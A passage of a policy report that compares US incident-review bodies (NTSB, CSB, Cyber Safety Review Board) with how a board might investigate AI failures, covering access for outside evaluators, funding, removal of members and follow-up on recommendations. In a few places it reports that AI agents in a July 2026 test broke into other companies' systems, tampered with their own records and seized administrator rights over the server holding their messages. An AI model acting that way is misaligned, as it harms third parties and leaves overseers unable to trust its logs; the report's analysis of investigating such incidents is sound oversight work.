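| METR's review of the July breach | Records that OpenAI agreed to supply | METR | Redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
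| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff with access similar to an employee's | METR | Require narrow redactions, but not veto the report |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each group | Each group | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Anthropic's terms look better for an investigator. In July METR had to request each set of records from OpenAI, and it took weeks to discover how much was missing. Someone with an employee's access can find records that nobody mentioned. Anthropic's promise not to veto a report is also valuable, although its value depends largely on how narrow the redactions turn out to be. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

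OpenAI has given more outside groups access, which reduces its dependence on any one group's judgment. But each group reviews only what it has agreed to review, so a failure that involves training, security and management might not be fully covered by any of them. OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication but can't require it. Even so, a group that wants to keep its access may find it hard to refuse.

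METR's staff at Anthropic are less independent than the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, though Anthropic compared the two. Those examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot end an examination because it dislikes the findings. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. METR also now works inside two competing companies, so it has to protect each one's secrets from the other while depending on both for access.

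These groups could help an incident review board, though they were not set up to be one. Reviewers who already know a company's systems could start work within hours of a failure, when logs are most likely to survive. But they may have missed the weakness that caused the failure, in which case someone else should judge their earlier work.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, proposes giving independent evaluators a legal right to evidence. The proposal is about stopping dangerous AI systems, but it would also help investigators afterward. An evaluator with this right could publish an unwelcome report without worrying that the company would withdraw its access. Current law offers little of this kind. Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven have binding rules on stopping an AI system.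 None fully explains what a company must preserve when it stops one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about why, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

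OpenAI called it a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

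Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has good reason to control sensitive information, since a record of how its agents broke into other companies would help a criminal. Korbak may have broken a real rule while doing what the job required. An outsider cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed.

The dismissals affect other employees the same way whoever is right. Someone at OpenAI who now gets a question from METR has to consider whether an honest answer could get them fired. The safest response is to answer only what METR asked or to send the question to a lawyer. METR interviewed nine researchers for its July review, and to find undisclosed problems, a reviewer needs such people to mention things it did not know to ask about. Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors, so these conversations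 should become more common.

The NTSB's confidentiality rules mostly protect the investigation from the companies that take part in it, whereas OpenAI's, by its own account, protected company information from how its staff handled it. NTSB investigators may question anyone with relevant knowledge, who may bring a lawyer or another representative. A company that joins an investigation may not withhold relevant information, and its experts need permission before passing what they learn back to colleagues.

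OpenAI and Anthropic could copy some of this by agreement. They could tell employees in writing that they may give assessors anything within the agreed scope, set up a secure channel for the most sensitive material, and promise not to punish anyone who used the channel in good faith. Without a law behind that promise, employees would still depend on the company to keep it.

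## Can the government steer or close the board?

A board whose members have no stake in any AI company still depends on the officials who appoint, fund and house it. Congress dealt with this problem in the 1970s, when the NTSB was part of the department whose safety record it judged.

### Why the NTSB left the Transportation Department

Even when it was part of the department, the NTSB was legally independent of the Secretary in its decisions. But it relied on the department for administrative support, and the FAA, which it criticized, reported to the same Secretary.

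In June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off near Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The crew landed safely. The NTSB recommended changing the door's locks and adding vents to relieve pressure on the floor. The FAA could have ordered these changes, but its administrator accepted the manufacturer's promise to send airlines a service bulletin, which the airlines did not have to follow. In March 1974 a similar door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

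Later that year Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which made the NTSB a separate agency in April 1975. Congress reasoned that the board would often have to criticize other agencies and their officials, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest.

Separation from the department would not by itself have prevented the Paris crash. The NTSB made the right recommendation while it was inside the department, and the FAA could have ignored an independent board too. But separation makes it safer for a board to keep criticizing. Jennifer Homendy did not work for the Secretary who oversees the FAA when she complained in January 2026 that the agency had refused to supply data.

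### The hack the CSRB never examined

President Biden's order creating the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) put it inside a government department, an arrangement that Congress had abandoned for the NTSB. The board belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, and CISA, one of the department's agencies, managed and funded it, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it an incident, Hanson reported.

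Biden's order required the board to start with SolarWinds, a Russian operation discovered in December 2020. Hackers hid malicious code in a software company's updates and used it to enter federal agencies and private companies. The board reviewed Log4j instead and never got to SolarWinds.

ProPublica pointed out in July 2024 that the board had not reviewed the SolarWinds hack. It had already reported that the hackers exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product that the company had known about and not fixed, so a review might have exposed problems at Microsoft well before the 2023 intrusion that the board later investigated. Officials replied that government and private experts had already studied SolarWinds closely.

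That reply is reasonable, and Greene now recommends that the board skip incidents that others are examining well enough. But Homeland Security was one of the agencies the hackers had breached, so its officials had a say in whether to hold a review that might have embarrassed their own department. There is no proof that this influenced them, but a board that cannot choose its own cases has no good way to dispel the suspicion.

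None of the three reviews the CSRB finished was mainly about a federal agency's own failure, so its harsh criticism of Microsoft doesn't show that it could have been as harsh toward the government.

Greene also wants the board to take a case only if the review is likely to produce tangible improvements in security. The rule is sensible for a small board, but an official who wanted to avoid a review could predict that it would achieve little. It would be safer for the board to apply the rule itself and publish its reasons for declining a case.

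### A creature of CISA

Greene thinks the board's lack of visible independence was perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. The board sent its recommendations to the secretary through CISA's director, so most companies saw it as part of CISA. That explains why victims of the Salt Typhoon hack were wary of confiding in the agency. The arrangement hurt both the board and CISA, which needs companies to tell it embarrassing things quickly so it can respond to emergencies.

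Greene would move the board's staff out of CISA, perhaps to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and would state in the charter that the board has no special access to other agencies' work. The move would probably reassure companies that are wary of CISA, but the office is part of the White House, where the president has more direct control. It might not be stable either. Rosenzweig (2026) complained in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that in November 2026 the country had no national cyber director, and that CISA had lacked a permanent leader since January 2025.

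Putting the board into law would not necessarily have solved this. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which Congress did not pass, would have given the board a basis in statute and made it harder to abolish. But the secretary would still have appointed the outside members, for two-year terms. They would have served in a personal capacity, alongside officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency.

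The ROOT CAUSE Act places its AI investigations board inside CISA, which raises the same difficulty. The administration overseeing that board has also just signed a safety accord with six companies the board might have to investigate.

### How the Salt Typhoon review ended

On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, removed the members of all the department's advisory committees. In his memo, Huffman wrote of "eliminating the misuse of resources," according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

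The order covered every committee, so it is not evidence that anyone wanted to stop this particular review. But it ended the board's investigation of how Chinese hackers got into at least nine large US telecommunications companies, and the board never published its findings. The administration did not need to dispute the board's conclusions, or even know what they were, to stop the review.

The administration left Biden's order in place while repealing others on cybersecurity, which Greene took as a sign that the board might return. In February 2025 Troy Edgar, the nominee for deputy secretary, told a Senate hearing that the department would bring the board back "at the right time."

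Others were less patient. In April a former member, Jamil Jaffer, said that somebody needed to do a "deep dive" into Salt Typhoon and that no part of the government was examining it adequately (Livesay 2025, *Former CSRB member calls for revival of investigation into Salt Typhoon campaign*). In May four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the board, writing that its absence was depriving the public of "a fuller accounting" of the hack (The Record, *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*).

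By late November 2026 the department had still not announced any new members. The board formally exists but has no one to conduct investigations.

It had several incidents to examine that month. Within six days, Microsoft's email service failed, the FAA stopped departures nationwide, a software fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and the National Security Agency's classified network went down. Officials did not attribute any of these incidents to hackers, and Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to fix software flaws that AI is exposing.

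Each organization explained its own failure, and no federal agency has published an account that covers them all. The FAA is investigating its stoppage with L3Harris, the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the two sites the FAA links to the problem. An independent board would want to question both the FAA and L3Harris.

Nobody can be sure that the old CSRB would have taken these cases. Its charter covered damaging network failures whether or not hackers caused them, but it had never reviewed an accident. Rosenzweig is probably right that the public will now never get an independent explanation.

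### The CSB's yearly fight for money

The executive branch cannot close the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) by memo, because Congress created it by statute. But Congress has to fund it every year, and the president can ask Congress not to. Trump has done this six times since 2017, according to *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026).

The White House budget office told Sherwood that the CSB is "an unconstitutional independent agency" and duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. The duplication complaint is weak, since neither regulator's main job is finding root causes. The constitutional objection is a more serious threat because it applies to any board a president can't direct, however useful its work.

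Congress kept funding the CSB throughout Trump's first term, as King & Spalding noted, and did so again for 2026. The White House had wanted the money "permanently canceled" by September 30, 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review. The CSB also requested no money for that year. Experts thought the White House had probably written that request, according to EHN's *White House proposal would shut down the nation's top chemical safety agency*, which summarized a Washington Post article.

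The CSB's founding law bars any official from making the board submit its budget request for approval before sending it to Congress. If the experts are right, the White House got around this protection. Congress wanted to hear what the board thought it needed, but the request it received may not have reflected the views of the board's leaders.

Uncertain funding can affect an investigation. On May 26, 2026, a tank of caustic liquid ruptured at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. The CSB sent a team, but the agency's funding was certain only through September, and its investigations usually take six to 18 months. Republicans in Congress proposed keeping the agency open but cutting its budget by more than 40 percent.

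The mill's owner said it was cooperating fully. A less willing company would have had a reason to stall, since delay is more attractive when the board might close before the case ends. Transocean resisted the CSB's subpoenas for years.

A president can also weaken a board by not filling its seats. The Senate can reject a nominee, but it cannot make the president choose one. The CSB has five seats, but in mid-2026 it had two members, both Biden nominees. Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump administration tries to slash funding for chemical disaster oversight* reports that Trump also left leadership posts empty in his first term, and that the board had 14 unfinished investigations by 2021.

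Even so, the two remaining members, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, wrote to the EPA that its plan to loosen rules on preventing chemical accidents would be a significant step backwards. An EPA spokesperson said the agency welcomed their input. So members of a threatened board can still criticize the government, though two people with an uncertain budget can't investigate much.

### Who can remove a member?

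The NTSB has had more stable funding, but the White House removed two of its members, Alvin Brown in May 2025 and Todd Inman in March 2026, according to *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026). By law, a president may remove a member only for one of three reasons, such as neglect of duty.

Those grounds may no longer protect anyone. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose commissioners were protected by the same wording. Trump had fired one of them, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, in March 2025 without claiming any of the three grounds. The only reason given was that her staying on would be inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

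A lower court had ruled the firing unlawful under Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 precedent from a similar dispute with President Franklin Roosevelt. The Supreme Court found the firing lawful by six votes to three, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court overruled Humphrey's Executor, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that protections against firing are unconstitutional for the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, as Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) explains.

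The Court reached the opposite result the same day in a case about the Federal Reserve, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. That exception probably won't help a new AI board. In a 2025 order, the Court had described the Federal Reserve as a uniquely structured, quasi-private body with a long history, and an AI board would have neither that structure nor that history.

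A review board could argue that the ruling does not cover it because it doesn't exercise executive power. The FTC sues companies and writes rules, while the NTSB and the CSB mainly investigate and recommend. In Buckley v. Valeo, a 1976 election law case, the Supreme Court treated gathering information as work that Congress could give even to a body whose members it had helped choose. But the Court said only officers of the executive branch could sue to enforce the law.

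The government could reply, with good reason, that both boards have powers a judge could see as executive. The NTSB decides appeals from pilots who have lost their certificates, the CSB has written a reporting rule, and both can go to court to enforce a subpoena. If a judge did see any of these as executive power, giving an AI board more power to obtain evidence might make its members easier to dismiss. A board that could only ask for documents would have the best claim to protection from dismissal, but the least power over a company that refused.

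Even if the ruling covers the CSB, it would probably not make the board itself unconstitutional, contrary to the budget office's claim. The president could dismiss its members, but Congress would still decide whether to have a board.

The NTSB is already short of people. Michael Graham, its vice chairman, announced in August that he would retire on October 2, less than five months after the Senate confirmed him for another term. Ryan reported that this would leave three members on the five-member board unless somebody joined first. The board needs a quorum of three to carry out its duties.

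The NTSB has only three members, so a single resignation or dismissal could stop it from deciding the cause of any accident. Having so few members also makes conflicts of interest harder to manage. One of the three, John DeLeeuw, is a former safety executive at American Airlines, and if he recused himself from a case involving that airline, only two members could vote.

Senator Ed Markey's proposed AI board would copy much of this structure, including the limit on how many members can come from one party. That limit does not require a president to fill the other seats. Trump fired both Democratic commissioners at the FTC, according to Sidley.

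Congress could make a board harder to stop without relying on protection from dismissal. It could fund the board for several years at a time, set the quorum at two, and let staff publish their factual findings if there are too few members to vote. It could also require the board to send its evidence to a congressional committee if it closes in the middle of a case. That rule might have preserved some of the Salt Typhoon work, although much of it was probably classified.

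The president could not have dismissed METR's investigators in July 2026 because they did not work for the government, but OpenAI could have ended their visits at any time.

### The European rule

In the European Union, by contrast, Regulation 996/2010 requires every member state to have a permanent air accident investigation authority that is functionally independent of the bodies that certify aircraft, license pilots and run air traffic control. Investigators may not take instructions from anyone, and governments must give them the means to do the job.

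A "functionally independent" investigator can still be part of a ministry. France and Germany both keep their air accident investigators attached to the transport ministry, much as the United States did with the NTSB before 1975. The main difference is that a French minister can't repeal the EU regulation that requires this independence to stop an inconvenient investigation, and the European Commission can take a country to court for breaking it. In the United States, Congress and the president can close a board they created.

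The regulation doesn't fully protect investigators from underfunding, since governments can argue about how much money is enough. It covers only aviation, but if the EU applied the same principle to AI, the AI Office could not investigate incidents itself, because it enforces the rules that an investigation might find inadequate.

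## Are the recommendations carried out?

An independent board with strong legal powers can still fail if nobody acts on its advice. The NTSB, the CSB and the CSRB cannot order changes, so they have to persuade the people who can make them. The NTSB has done this the longest and publishes the most detailed record of its results.

### How the NTSB follows up

The NTSB addresses each recommendation to whoever it thinks can best fix the problem, which may be a regulator, a manufacturer, a trade association or a state. Staff try to word each one so that they can later check whether the recipient complied. The agency can issue recommendations before the final report. In 2025 it issued 14 urgent recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

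Recipients should reply within 90 days. Staff then study the reply and propose a status, which the board's members have to approve. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen statuses, and these five matter most for judging uptake:

| Status | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient has a plan that would satisfy the recommendation |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or is moving too slowly, but the NTSB still hopes to change its mind |
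| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has finished the work |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refuses and the NTSB has run out of arguments, or too much time has passed |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient has convinced the NTSB that the recommendation was wrong or unnecessary |

The last status is useful because it lets the NTSB drop a proposed fix without recording a refusal, for example when a manufacturer knows the fix would create a new hazard.

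The NTSB expects an update at least once a year on open recommendations, and closing one usually takes several years. Roggow (2025) studied 187 aviation recommendations in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* and found between two and several dozen letters on each. In 2025 NTSB staff reviewed 132 replies, held 62 meetings with recipients and followed up 138 times by email or phone. The FAA keeps its own public database of the recommendations it receives from the NTSB and its responses.

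Congress has sometimes had to press for replies to recommendations. According to notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, it ordered transportation officials in 2002 to comply fully with the reply rule for recommendations on pipeline safety. A year later it required progress reports on open recommendations about 15-passenger vans, railroad crossings and medical certificates for commercial drivers.

### What the acceptance rate measures

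For decades the NTSB has reported that recipients accept about four in five of its recommendations. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The rate varies so little that it is probably cumulative rather than calculated separately for each year. FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives* reported that it was still above 80% in 2017.

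The newest annual numbers look better. In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, so about 90% were acceptable. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* gives lower totals, 67 and 9, but almost the same share.

That share leaves out recommendations that recipients are still resisting, because the NTSB generally closes a recommendation as unacceptable only after it has given up on persuading the recipient. Until then, the recommendation stays open, even if the recipient has flatly refused it. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard were open with an unacceptable response.

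| Agency | Closed as acceptable, 2025 | Closed as unacceptable, 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | 3 | 0 | 6 |
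| Others in the Transportation Department | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The 197 built up over many years, so comparing them with a single year's closures would be misleading. Still, the FAA accounted for six of the seven unacceptable closures, even though it can turn the NTSB's advice into binding rules. A board can therefore rely on a regulator to enforce its recommendations only when the regulator agrees with them.

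Uptake may also be slowing. The NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptably addressed in 2025, well below the five-year average of 188, though it says the number fluctuates for various reasons. It had 1,143 open recommendations at the end of September 2025, compared with 989 in the early 2000s, which it said at the time was the lowest number since 1975.

Companies may be harder to persuade than governments. The NTSB reports that in the 2025 fiscal year it sent 39 of its 138 new recommendations to private companies, but companies accounted for only 10 of the 79 it closed as acceptable. This is weak evidence, because most closures concern recommendations from earlier years, when the NTSB may have sent companies a smaller share.

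An acceptable closure means that the recipient did what the NTSB asked, but the NTSB may have asked for little. In 2021 a ship's anchor struck an underwater pipeline off California, and crude oil leaked into San Pedro Bay. The NTSB asked the federal pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging operators to adopt safety management systems, which are organization-wide methods of finding and reducing risks. The regulator published the bulletin in March 2025. It didn't require pipeline companies to do anything, but the NTSB lists the recommendation among its successes.

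In other ways the rate understates the NTSB's influence, because some recipients act before it recommends anything. After a light rail vehicle hit the end of its track near Philadelphia in May 2025, the local transit agency worked with investigators and cut the approach speed at stations where the track ends from 15 to 5 miles per hour. The NTSB counted 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025, 84% more than the year before. It is hard to know how many would have happened without the NTSB. For example, Atmos Energy found and repaired 2,206 gas leaks in Jackson, Mississippi, after two explosions there destroyed three homes, but a gas company has reasons to fix leaks even without an investigation.

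### Fifty recommendations after the Washington collision

Agencies can respond very differently to recommendations from the same investigation, as they did after the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport. The NTSB's report on the collision contained 74 findings and addressed 50 recommendations to the FAA, the Army, the Defense Department and the Transportation Department.

The quickest result came before the report. In March 2025 the NTSB found that the airspace design around the airport posed an intolerable risk and issued urgent recommendations, which it says the Transportation Secretary acted on immediately.

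The slowest recommendation concerned ADS-B, short for Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast. Aircraft with ADS-B Out transmit their positions, and those with ADS-B In receive other aircraft's positions, including ones that ground stations relay from radar, and show them to the pilots. The FAA requires ADS-B Out in crowded airspace but has never required ADS-B In. Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that the Army helicopter was not transmitting its position through ADS-B on the night of the collision because of security concerns, even though it was on a training flight.

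NTSB chair Homendy said ADS-B In could have warned the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before, according to *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026). The board had already urged the FAA several times over two decades to require the system, including after a 2019 midair collision near Ketchikan, Alaska.

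The main objection was cost. Sam Graves, who chairs the House transportation committee, argued that a mandate would burden the owners of small private planes. Homendy answered that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. Fitting an airliner costs around $50,000, and American Airlines had already equipped 298 of its Airbus A321s. At that price, equipping them all would have cost about $15 million, which is not much for a large airline.

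### The FAA's replies and two rival bills

In December 2025, before the NTSB issued its final report, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In on every aircraft that has to carry ADS-B Out. The bill then fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House under fast-track rules.

House committees wrote a rival bill, the ALERT Act, which they said would address all 50 recommendations. The NTSB disagreed. In a February 26 letter signed by all four board members, it told the committees that many key provisions fell short, including the one on ADS-B In, and that it could not support the bill (NTSB, 2026).

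The committees met the NTSB several times over the next few weeks and rewrote the bill. In March the NTSB welcomed the new text, concluding in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that it would address the recommendations once the agencies had finished the required work. The House passed the bill in April by 396 votes to 10.

This is good evidence that the NTSB has influence beyond its formal powers. It could not vote on the bill or block it, but its refusal to endorse a bill presented as carrying out its recommendations was awkward for the sponsors. The committees might have been less willing to start again for a newer board without the NTSB's reputation.

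The FAA moved more slowly. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in July that the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. In September the NTSB judged the FAA's replies to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable, partly because the FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In. The FAA pointed out that it was reviewing helicopter routes in six major cities, had finished reviews in four others and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and planes apart.

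By December, Congress was close to settling the matter. Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced a deal on civilian aircraft on November 17, and four House and Senate committees agreed on the military provisions on December 7. The final bill, still called the ROTOR Act, would require airliners and other covered aircraft to have ADS-B In by the end of 2031 and let some smaller ones use portable devices, according to Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*.

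The bill would also narrow the exception that lets military aircraft fly without transmitting. Routine flights, practice flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The FAA would have a year to change its rules, and auditors would check how agencies used the narrower exception. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that high-security missions would stay exempt and that both chambers still had to vote.

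On the day of the deal, 47 of the 50 recommendations were still open, though some may be well advanced, since "open" can cover anything from refusal to nearly finished work. If Congress passes the bill, the deadline for ADS-B In will fall almost seven years after the collision. The NTSB faces this delay even though the disaster killed 67 people, families kept lobbying, the regulator had the power to act and no senator voted against the idea.

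### Train control took even longer

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train before it can pass a red signal, take a curve too fast or hit another train. The NTSB began calling for this kind of technology after a 1969 collision in Darien, Connecticut. Congress did not require it until 2008, weeks after a commuter train ran a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people.

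Even after Congress required positive train control, the railroads were slow to install it. Congress gave them until the end of 2015, then extended the deadline, and they finished in December 2020. In May 2015 an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. The NTSB concluded that positive train control would have prevented the accident.

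Railroads had a better argument for delay than airlines did, because they had to equip tens of thousands of miles of track as well as the trains. But the NTSB was right about the technology for almost four decades before it became mandatory. An average acceptance rate of 80% counts this recommendation the same as a request for a new bulletin.

### Why recipients accept some recommendations and ignore others

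Sweedler, a former executive in the NTSB's recommendations office, counted nearly 9,000 of the board's recommendations to more than 1,250 recipients between 1967 and 1995. Recipients had accepted and carried out more than 80% of them. Roggow cites this as one of the few broad reviews and considers a new one overdue.

Roggow's study used software to score the tone of the letters between the NTSB and its recipients. The tone stayed mostly the same over time and from one letter to the next, but it varied between recipients and among recommendations with an unacceptable status. The software cannot recognize sarcasm or double negatives. Even accurate scores would not show why a recipient refused a recommendation, since a refusal letter is likely to sound negative whatever the reason.

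Other research that Roggow reviews suggests three influences:

- **Persuasion.** Coogan examined two NTSB reports on railway accidents in Chicago and argued that they failed to convince the city's transit authority, which rejected the recommendations. Coogan did not analyze the letters that followed, where the authority might have explained its reasons.
- **Fatal accidents.** Waycaster and colleagues compared safety improvements across types of transport from 2002 to 2009. Regulators had tightened the rules for commercial aviation far more than for the others, partly because of investigations into major crashes.
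- **Deadlines.** Karanikas found no standard expectation of how fast recipients should act, and proposed measuring the gap between a recommendation's due date and its completion. Roggow points out that an investigating body may have no authority to set a due date.

The finding on fatal accidents is consistent with the Washington collision and positive train control. This is a problem for a board that wants to prevent accidents by studying near misses, because a near miss leaves no grieving families to lobby Congress for the board's recommendations.

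The NTSB used to create some of this pressure itself. From 1990 to 2023 it published a Most Wanted List of the safety improvements it cared about most, many of them unresolved. Some stayed on the list for years, so publicity did not guarantee action. The agency has since replaced the list with a monthly feature on recommendations that recipients have carried out, which rewards companies that cooperate but puts little pressure on the rest.

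### How the CSB and the CSRB keep track

The CSB grades replies much as the NTSB does, separating open recommendations from closed ones and acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, according to J. J. Keller, a company that advises businesses on regulation. Staff recommend a status, and board members act on that recommendation.

The CSB is stricter than the NTSB when a recipient doesn't reply. If it has received no answer within 270 days, it marks the response unacceptable. The NTSB's definitions contain no such cutoff, though it can eventually close a recommendation as unacceptable if nobody ever replies. The CSB also expects a written timetable before it will call a plan acceptable. These small differences make it harder for a company to do nothing without anyone noticing.

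BP agreed to the Baker Panel on the day the CSB asked for it, but the CSB was still investigating the Texas City explosion then. Following up on older recommendations takes staff and money, and the CSB has little of either. If Congress let the agency close, no one would be left to ask companies about their open recommendations.

The CSRB is in a worse position because nobody has to respond to its recommendations and it no longer has members to ask about progress. Outsiders know how Microsoft responded mainly because the company announced it. The 19 recommendations in the Log4j report went to many organizations, and the board did not ask companies that ignored them why they had done so.

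The board proposed that CISA check cloud providers every year, which would have tracked whether some of the board's recommendations were followed. But this proposal was also a recommendation, so it depended on CISA's willingness to carry it out.

### Who would answer an AI board?

No US regulator licenses frontier developers, so an AI board would have no equivalent of the FAA to send its recommendations to. If a board had investigated the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, it might have advised OpenAI to stop a test whenever agents gain administrator access to an internal server, and all frontier developers to check hacking tests for impossible tasks. It might also have asked California to lower its reporting threshold. California could change its law, but no agency could have made the companies change their tests.

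The NTSB has dealt with gaps like this by sending recommendations to many recipients at once. In March 2023, natural gas leaked into a candy factory in West Reading, Pennsylvania, and exploded, killing seven people. One of the problems was the lack of gas alarms in many commercial buildings. The NTSB sent its recommendations to the pipeline regulator and OSHA, but also to all 50 states, several gas industry associations and the organizations that write model building and fire codes. A model code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, but then every new building there has to comply.

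An AI board could try the same approach, though the recipients would have less power over the companies:

| Possible recipient | What it could do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Change its own tests, monitoring and staffing | Can refuse without giving a reason |
| NIST | Add the advice to its voluntary practices | Companies can ignore them |
| The White House task force | Press the six companies that signed the accord | Depends on the president's priorities |
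| California and New York | Change their reporting rules | Neither state licenses developers |
| The EU's AI Office | Order corrective measures under the AI Act | Has no duty to consider a US board's advice |
| Insurers and large customers | Make the advice a condition of cover or a contract | Rich developers may not need them |

The board would most likely address its recommendations to NIST, so it should be careful about how it counts success. If it asked NIST to publish guidance and NIST did so, the board could close the recommendation as acceptable even if no developer read the guidance. The pipeline bulletin followed the same path. To find out whether anything had changed, the board would have to ask the developers too.

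Some companies adopt recommendations willingly. In 2022 a missing ring let part of a seaplane's tail controls unscrew in flight, and the plane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board. The NTSB made three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, which changed its maintenance manual and warned operators about unapproved parts. The NTSB closed all three in April 2026. But De Havilland was under more pressure than a frontier developer would be, because it has regulators in Canada and the United States, and the NTSB had sent recommendations to them as well.

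The easiest improvement would be to give frontier developers the same duty to reply to recommendations that the Transportation Secretary has. The board would publish and grade each reply. Congress could also adopt the CSB's rule on silence, so that the board would record a developer that never replied as having refused. These changes would not require a new regulator or let the board order anyone to change a model.

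A duty to reply would not guarantee that recommendations are carried out, since the board has found 60 of the FAA's responses unacceptable. It would mainly help people who have the power the board lacks. In September 2026 Homendy could tell Congress and the press how many of the FAA's answers the board had rejected, and ADS-B In was in the final bill three months later. Today, lawmakers who wanted to press OpenAI about its tests would first have to find out what the company had agreed to do.

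The reply would be useful only if the recommendation were specific. A company can accept advice to "strengthen oversight" and then decide for itself that it has complied. It would be much harder to falsely claim to have followed a recommendation to stop a test within an hour of an alert like the one on June 27 and keep the agents' logs until someone has explained what happened.

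## How far do these precedents carry over to AI?

Advice that specific depends on good evidence, and an AI failure leaves different evidence from a plane crash. If a manufacturer refuses to talk to the NTSB, investigators still have the wreckage. After an AI failure, the developer and its customers hold most of the evidence, including the prompts, logs, records of the tools the system used, and the model itself. They can refuse to share it, and some of it disappears within seconds if nobody saves it.

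Ortega argues that aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens are good templates for AI because the worst failures in each could kill thousands of people. That is a reason to give AI investigators similar powers, but it does not show that the same methods would work.

### Logs instead of wreckage

Some of the differences make AI incidents easier to investigate. Investigators can copy digital records exactly, so several teams can work on the same evidence at once. In the July breach, they could also read what agents wrote as they decided what to do, whereas crash investigators have to infer much of a pilot's reasoning from cockpit audio. A model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it reached a decision, but most accidents leave no comparable record.

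A plane cannot edit its flight recorder, but the agents in July tampered with some of their own records and gained administrator rights over the server that held their messages. An AI board would have to check whether the system under investigation had changed the evidence. This is easier if the company sends its logs somewhere the agents cannot reach.

Timing also matters more for AI incidents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear, an idea adapted from ordinary computer forensics, where investigators copy a machine's memory before its disk.

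| Evidence, most fragile first | What happens to it |
| --- | --- |
| Memory of the AI chips, including the model's internal activity | The system may overwrite it during a single request |
| The full text the model was working from: instructions, request and any documents it looked up | Usually lost when the request ends, unless somebody logs it |
| Messages to tools and other computers, while in transit | Lost unless somebody was recording the traffic |
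| Ordinary memory of the machine running the agent | Recoverable in principle, but hard to interpret with current tools |
| Logs of requests and answers | Usually recoverable if the company kept them |
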